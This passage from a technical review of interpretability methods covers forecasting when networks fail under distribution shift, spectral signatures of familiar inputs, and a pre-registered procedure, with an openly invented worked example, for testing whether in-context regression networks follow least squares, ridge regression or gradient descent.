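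| Task and change | Counterfactual simulation | Best score from answer probabilities | Better probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the unrepeated name; Chinese names | 0.997 | 0.767 | 0.607 |
| Check a price range; new currency symbol | 0.856 | 0.631 | 0.627 |
| Name a city's country; examples all from one country | 0.931 | 0.739 | 0.858 |
| Multiple-choice questions; distracting extra option | 0.810 | 0.770 | 0.698 |
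| Refuse questions about Harry Potter; longer passages | 0.860 | 0.931 | 0.830 |

Counterfactual simulation was best in eight of the ten tests with changed prompts. Its advantage was less consistent on familiar prompts, where a probe did better on the price task (0.955 against 0.907). The advantage also grew with the size of the shift. In the city task, the model's accuracy was 89% when the examples came from Vietnam and 72% when they came from Suriname. The best score from answer probabilities was 0.933 with the Vietnam examples and 0.739 with the Suriname examples, while counterfactual simulation stayed at 0.93.

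Li and colleagues could forecast behavior from heads that didn't support it because they were comparing many networks, and a by-product of training can distinguish one network from another. Huang and colleagues compared inputs to a single model. They needed to know whether a particular computation had worked, which is why causal evidence was so useful.

The method is significantly limited as a forecast because it needs the new input and usually the model's answer to it. It can flag an answer as unreliable, but engineers can't use it to identify beforehand which inputs will cause trouble. It also requires knowing at least part of the mechanism. On the multiple-choice questions, where the known mechanism covers little more than the format, it predicted failure only slightly better than answer probabilities did.

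Swapping estimated weights between contexts, as described earlier, would be a similar test for regression. It would show whether the later layers use the estimate normally, but not whether the estimate is right. With too few examples, a network that runs least squares perfectly would pass the test and still give wrong answers.

### A signature of familiar contexts

Hill and colleagues looked for a warning sign in the activations of the regression networks that failed on inputs from outside their training subspace. For each context, they formed a matrix $Z$ whose rows are the activations just before the final readout, one row per input position. The singular value decomposition $Z = P\Sigma V^\top$ gives the directions in which the activations are largest.

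In the network trained on the subspace $A$, the two leading directions were almost the same for every context from $A$. For contexts from the perpendicular subspace $B$, they varied from one context to the next. The researchers call the stable pair of directions a spectral signature. They computed reference directions $v_1^*$ and $v_2^*$ from 20 pooled contexts and compared each new context with them:

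$$c = (v_1^*\cdot v_1,\; v_2^*\cdot v_2)$$

They fitted a two-dimensional Gaussian to the values of $c$ for some familiar contexts and marked the region that should contain 95% of them. On average, 94% of the other contexts from $A$ fell inside this region, but only 19% of those from $B$ did. For a network trained on the full space, the figures were 91% for $A$ and 93% for $B$. This control shows that the signature reflects what a network was trained on rather than a peculiarity of the inputs from $B$.

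Used as an alarm, the test would catch about 81% of the contexts from $B$ and wrongly flag about 6% of those from $A$. Its usefulness depends on how often unfamiliar contexts occur. If they made up 1% of all contexts, only about one alarm in eight would be correct.

The signature is also related to the size of the error. The squared length of $c$ had a correlation of $-0.56$ with a context's average loss, so contexts that matched the reference directions tended to have lower losses. A linear fit explains about 31% of the variation in loss. But the calculation combines contexts from $A$ and $B$, which differ in both quantities, so some of the correlation must come from the difference between the groups. The paper doesn't report how well the signature predicts loss within either group.

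Hill and colleagues found a similar pattern when the language model Qwen3-4B decoded words whose letters had all been shifted a fixed number of places along the alphabet. The model decoded 43% of words with the common shift of 13 places and 10% with the rarer shift of 4. The leading directions were less consistent for the rarer shift. Because they compared only two shifts, the difference could reflect difficulty rather than familiarity.

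### Detecting unfamiliar inputs is not predicting the error

*At the Edge of Understanding* also reports that unfamiliar inputs, from subtle typos to prompts designed to bypass safety training, change a language model's internal activity. It detects these changes with sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into a large number of features, only a few of which are active at once.

But unfamiliar inputs don't always cause failures. Garg and colleagues' network, for example, still predicted well on contexts from a random subspace. Failures can also occur on familiar inputs, such as contexts with too few examples to determine the weights, and a detector of unfamiliar activity would probably miss them.

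Some measures aim to predict performance rather than familiarity. In *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?*, Banerjee, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026) score an image classifier by how consistent each class's circuit stays across image styles and how distinct it stays from other classes' circuits. Across 48 classifiers, this score had a rank correlation of 0.88 with accuracy on unfamiliar styles, compared with 0.58 for a standard measure of similarity between activations. They prove that the score recovers the true ranking given enough sampled styles, but the proof assumes that a more accurate classifier always has a higher average score. *Inside-Out* similarly uses circuits in vision transformers to choose a model before deployment and to monitor it afterward. A ranking can help to choose between models, but it does not show which mistakes the chosen model will make.

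The theory of estimators allows much more specific forecasts when it applies. For a linear-attention layer, it gives the exact factor by which rescaled inputs distort the predictions. Knowing several of a network's mechanisms can lead to equally specific forecasts. If a network uses the label for one prediction and the latest state for the next, a misleading label should make it predict the next state of the wrong system, but its following prediction should be nearly normal. The spectral signature doesn't show whether a prediction will be too large, too small or in the wrong direction.

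## A procedure for testing a new model

Most comparisons so far between a network's failures and an estimator's theory were made in hindsight, because the experimenters didn't write down the estimator's predictions before running the tests. Someone testing a new model can avoid this by writing the predictions down first. The procedure below uses a regression network with 20 dimensions and 40 examples, but most of it also applies to filtering.

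### Fix the candidates and their settings

The procedure starts with several candidate algorithms. If training used a finite list of tasks, the list predictor should be one of them. Long contexts from listed tasks can't distinguish it from ridge regression because, as *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) notes, both converge to the true task.

Choose each candidate's free settings, such as the ridge penalty, to minimize its disagreement with the network on training-like contexts. Include short contexts, which reveal the penalty most clearly. Then check the fit on fresh training-like contexts, drop any candidate that doesn't match, and freeze the settings of the rest.

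Data similar to the training data sometimes can't determine a setting that affects behavior under distribution shift. In a direction where $X^\top X$ has eigenvalue 3, 50 gradient steps of size 0.01 recover 78.2% of the true weight, and 100 steps of size 0.005 recover 77.9%. Tripling the inputs multiplies the eigenvalues by nine, so an eigenvalue of 40 becomes 360. Gradient descent then diverges with the larger step size but still converges with the smaller one. The researcher must either choose the step size and number of steps in advance or accept that "gradient descent" alone doesn't predict the model's behavior on tripled inputs.

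### Vary the context and the training separately

A shift is useful if the candidates disagree about it, as the two rules did in the parentheses test of Li and colleagues.

The most important comparison is between poor excitation in the context and poor coverage in training. The tester splits the input space into perpendicular 10-dimensional subspaces $A$ and $B$, as Hill and colleagues did, and trains two groups of networks. One group trains only on inputs from $A$, and the other trains on inputs from a new random 10-dimensional subspace for each sequence. Every training context has ten dimensions in both groups, so the groups differ only in coverage.

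Then test both groups on noiseless contexts of 40 examples from $B$, with queries from all of $B$. Half the contexts span $B$ and half span only five of its ten directions. The relative errors should be:

| | Training covered $B$ | Training never covered $B$ |
|---|---|---|
| Context spans $B$ | Least squares: 0. Coverage explanation: near 0 | Least squares: 0. Coverage explanation: large |
| Context spans half of $B$ | Both: about 0.5 | Least squares: 0.5. Coverage explanation: 0.5 or more |

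Least squares predicts that the error will differ between the rows but not between the columns. The top right cell is the most informative because the context there determines the answer and only training coverage is missing. No method can have an average error below 0.5 in the bottom row, so a large error there is weak evidence about the algorithm.

With five directions instead of ten, the experimenter can keep either the variance per direction or the average input length the same, but not both. Running both versions is worthwhile.

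### Measure disagreement as well as error

The model's error compares its prediction $M(P)$ with the true answer $y^*$. Its disagreement with an algorithm compares $M(P)$ with the algorithm's prediction $A(P)$ on the same context and query:

$$E(M) = \frac{\mathbb{E}[(M(P)-y^*)^2]}{\mathbb{E}[(y^*)^2]}, \qquad D(M,A) = \frac{\mathbb{E}[(M(P)-A(P))^2]}{\mathbb{E}[(y^*)^2]}$$

Apart from the scaling, $D$ is the squared prediction difference that Akyürek and colleagues used on training-like data.

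Equal errors can hide very different predictions. Suppose one predictor always gives 70% of the true answer and another gives 130%. Both have an error of 0.09, but their disagreement is 0.36, four times as large. In general,

$$\big|\sqrt{E(M)}-\sqrt{E(A)}\big| \;\le\; \sqrt{D(M,A)} \;\le\; \sqrt{E(M)}+\sqrt{E(A)}$$

so a plot of two matching error curves is compatible with anything from perfect agreement to errors in opposite directions.

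One possible pass mark is that $D(M,A)$ be less than a quarter of $D(A,B)$. Because the square root of $D$ behaves like a distance, a model that meets this mark must be closer to $A$ than to the rival $B$.

*Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens* (2024) measures how much transformers and least squares disagree on contexts altered to force a chosen wrong prediction. They disagreed more as that prediction became more unusual, and much more when the alterations targeted the transformer than when they targeted least squares. Shifts chosen only from the estimator's theory may therefore miss weaknesses specific to the network.

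### Include two simple rivals

The researcher should also compare the theory's predictions with two forecasts that need no knowledge of the algorithm. The first is that error under shift equals error on training-like data, and the second is that error grows with distance from the training data. For the second, the researcher has to choose the distance measure in advance, and can estimate the growth rate from one shift that doesn't count toward the score.

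A theory can rank the shifts in the same order as the distance rule and still make more precise predictions. For the rotated tasks of Kwon and colleagues, the $\sin^2\theta$ formula gives 25% at 30 degrees and 75% at 60. A straight line from 0% at 0 degrees to 100% at 90 gives 33% and 67%. Both rise with the angle, so only measurements precise enough to distinguish these values can favor the theory.

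### Write down the forecasts

*Natural Ungrokking* (2026), a study of which rules language models retain during pretraining, is a good example of this step. It committed its predictions and thresholds to version control before the relevant data existed or had been read. Seven groups of predictions each had a falsifier, a result that would count decisively against them, and two of these results occurred. A prediction was unscoreable, rather than a pass or failure, if a measurement or intervention failed a validity check. For regression, predictions about a network that never learned the training task would be unscoreable.

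Numerical pass marks matter because, as *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) argues, they prevent a claim that misses one from being quietly replaced with a weaker one. Listing what may vary between networks also helps. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) separates the parts of its account that every transformer doing the task should share from those that depend on training. For the regression estimators here, predictions must scale with the outputs in every network, but the ridge penalty may differ.

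### Repeat over training seeds

Networks with the same design can learn different solutions, as Hagiwara found for regression on one variable, so the whole test should be repeated on networks trained with different random seeds. Confidence intervals computed by resampling only the test contexts miss this variation. Garg and colleagues computed theirs this way for their main network, using 1,280 contexts. In a gaze-estimation experiment in *Attribution Through the Decoder* (2026), an interval based on training seeds was about six times as wide as one based on test images.

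Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), in *The MultiBERTs*, give a method that covers both sources of variation. Applied here, it works as follows:

1. Test every network on the same contexts and record each squared disagreement with the algorithm.
2. Draw as many networks as there are, with replacement, and separately draw as many contexts as there are, with replacement.
3. Average the recorded values over all the drawn pairs.
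4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 several thousand times. The middle 95% of the averages is the interval.

The estimator has no training seed, so it stays fixed. Comparing two separately trained groups of networks requires drawing each group's seeds independently but using the same contexts for both. When Sellam and colleagues compared two ways of reducing gender bias in a language model, the p-value was 0.132 when they accounted for variation in both seeds and test examples, 0.005 with seeds alone, and 0.053 with test examples alone.

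More contexts can't make up for too few networks. Suppose the average disagreement has a standard deviation of 0.01 across networks and 0.05 across contexts. With 10 networks and 1,000 contexts, the margin of error is about 0.007. Using 10,000 contexts reduces it only to 0.0063, while using 20 networks with the original 1,000 contexts reduces it to 0.0054.

A two-sided sign test needs at least six seeds to reach $p < 0.05$, even if they all agree. *Synthetic and Derived Training Images for Campus Waste Detection* (2026) points out that four unanimous runs can't reach this threshold, and *Longer Records, Broader Invariance* (2026) makes the same point about five runs and a related rank test. The bootstrap interval is also too narrow with few seeds. If seeds cause most of the variation, it's about 37% narrower than a standard $t$-interval with five networks and 18% narrower with ten. Reporting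 each network separately also helps, since an average over two groups with different algorithms may describe neither.

### A worked example

Suppose a researcher trains ten networks on standard Gaussian inputs and weights, with output noise of variance 1. The candidates are least squares, ridge regression with $\lambda = 1$, and 50 gradient steps of size 0.01. The researcher adjusts the test contexts so that the eigenvalues of $X^\top X$ have exact values, which are all 40 when there is no shift. If a candidate recovers a share $f$ of the true weight in a direction with eigenvalue $s$, then that direction contributes

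$$(1-f)^2 + \frac{f^2}{s}$$

to its error, and the average over directions is the forecast. The shares are 1 for least squares, $s/(s+1)$ for ridge regression and $1-(1-0.01s)^{50}$ for gradient descent.

The four shifts are:

- Weak directions: ten eigenvalues fall to 1 and the others rise to 79, which keeps the average input length the same. Queries don't change.
- Tripled inputs: all inputs triple, including the query, so every eigenvalue is 360.
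- Tripled outputs: the weights and the noise both triple.
- Query outside the span: the context covers only ten directions, and the query lies in the other ten.

The distance rule uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. The divergence per example is about 15 for the weak directions, 61 for tripled inputs and 3 for tripled outputs. The growth rate comes from a milder spare shift with a divergence of 1.4 and an invented error of 0.035.

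All the observations below are invented, but they are of a plausible size given the published results.

| Shift | Least squares | Ridge | Gradient descent | Nothing changes | Distance rule | Observed error (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.025 | 0.024 | 0.025 | – | – | 0.027 |
| Weak directions | 0.51 | 0.26 | 0.27 | 0.027 | 0.11 | 0.28 |
| Tripled inputs | 0.003 | 0.003 | Diverges | 0.027 | 0.37 | 0.070 |
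| Tripled outputs | 0.025 | 0.024 | 0.025 | 0.027 | 0.043 | 0.032 |
| Query outside the span | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.027 | No forecast | 1.02 |

Before the test, the researcher set 0.05 as the pass mark for disagreement between the network and an algorithm. Least squares and ridge regression disagree by 0.25 on the weak directions, so a network that disagrees with one of them by less than 0.05 there must be closer to that one than to the other.

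| Shift | Disagreement with least squares (invented) | With ridge (invented) | With gradient descent (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak directions | 0.27, fail | 0.024, pass | 0.031, pass |
| Tripled inputs | 0.067, fail | 0.067, fail | Very large, fail |
| Tripled outputs | 0.008, pass | 0.008, pass | 0.008, pass |
| Query outside the span | 0.02, not scored | 0.02, not scored | 0.02, not scored |

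Suppose every 95% interval lies entirely on one side of the mark. The results in the weak directions then rule out least squares but can't distinguish ridge regression from gradient descent, whose predictions differ by only 0.011. The results with tripled inputs count against all three candidates. The results with tripled outputs support the candidates no more than they support "nothing changes". They could have counted against the candidates too, as they might for the published networks that failed on larger outputs.

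In this example, the disagreement with ridge regression equals the network's error minus the ridge error, because ridge regression is the Bayesian answer on all these contexts. For the other candidates, the researcher has to measure disagreement separately.

On the three scored shifts, the typical (geometric mean) factor between forecast and observed error is 3.9 for least squares, 3.3 for ridge regression, 3.2 for "nothing changes" and 2.6 for the distance rule. By this average, ridge regression forecasts worse than both simple baselines. But on the weak directions it is off by a factor of only 1.1, while "nothing changes" is off by a factor of 10. On tripled inputs, ridge regression is off by a factor of 25. The researcher can claim that ridge regression predicts these networks' errors on the weak directions at ordinary input lengths, but not on larger inputs. Training new networks on a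 wider range of input lengths would show whether poor coverage in training caused the failure on tripled inputs.

### Common mistakes

Tuning the baseline on the test data can make almost any theory look right. In the example, ridge regression with a penalty of 128 would match the observed error of 0.070 on tripled inputs. But with no shift, the same penalty would give an error of 0.58 instead of 0.027. A setting that changes from one test to the next, or that nobody recorded before testing, is a sign of this kind of tuning.

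If a test changes the scale and direction of the inputs together, either change could explain a failure. A difference in average input length between test sets is a sign of this problem. When Hill and colleagues blended inputs from their two subspaces, the average squared length was 10 at either end and 5 in the middle, and it was 20 for their full-space inputs. Least squares works under both changes, so their evidence against least squares as the model's algorithm still holds, but the blended inputs can't show how much of the error comes from direction alone. Dividing each blend by $\sqrt{t^2+(1-t)^2}$ would keep the average squared length constant.

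Another mistake is to average the error over context lengths. The signs are a single error figure reported without the number of examples, or a nonzero error for least squares on noiseless contexts that determine the answer once they are long enough. Averaged over contexts of 0 to 40 examples, the error of least squares is 0.26 when inputs come from all 20 dimensions and 0.13 when they come from a 10-dimensional subspace, even though the algorithm is the same and its error at 40 examples is zero in both cases.

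The easiest way to overrate a theory is to credit it for predicting a failure that any estimator would share. For the query outside the span, the least-squares forecast is almost exactly right and the "nothing changes" forecast is wrong by a factor of 38, but every candidate makes the same forecast as least squares, so the result doesn't favor least squares over the others. A reviewer can spot this mistake by looking for a missing column for the best possible predictor, or a row in which all the candidates have the same number.
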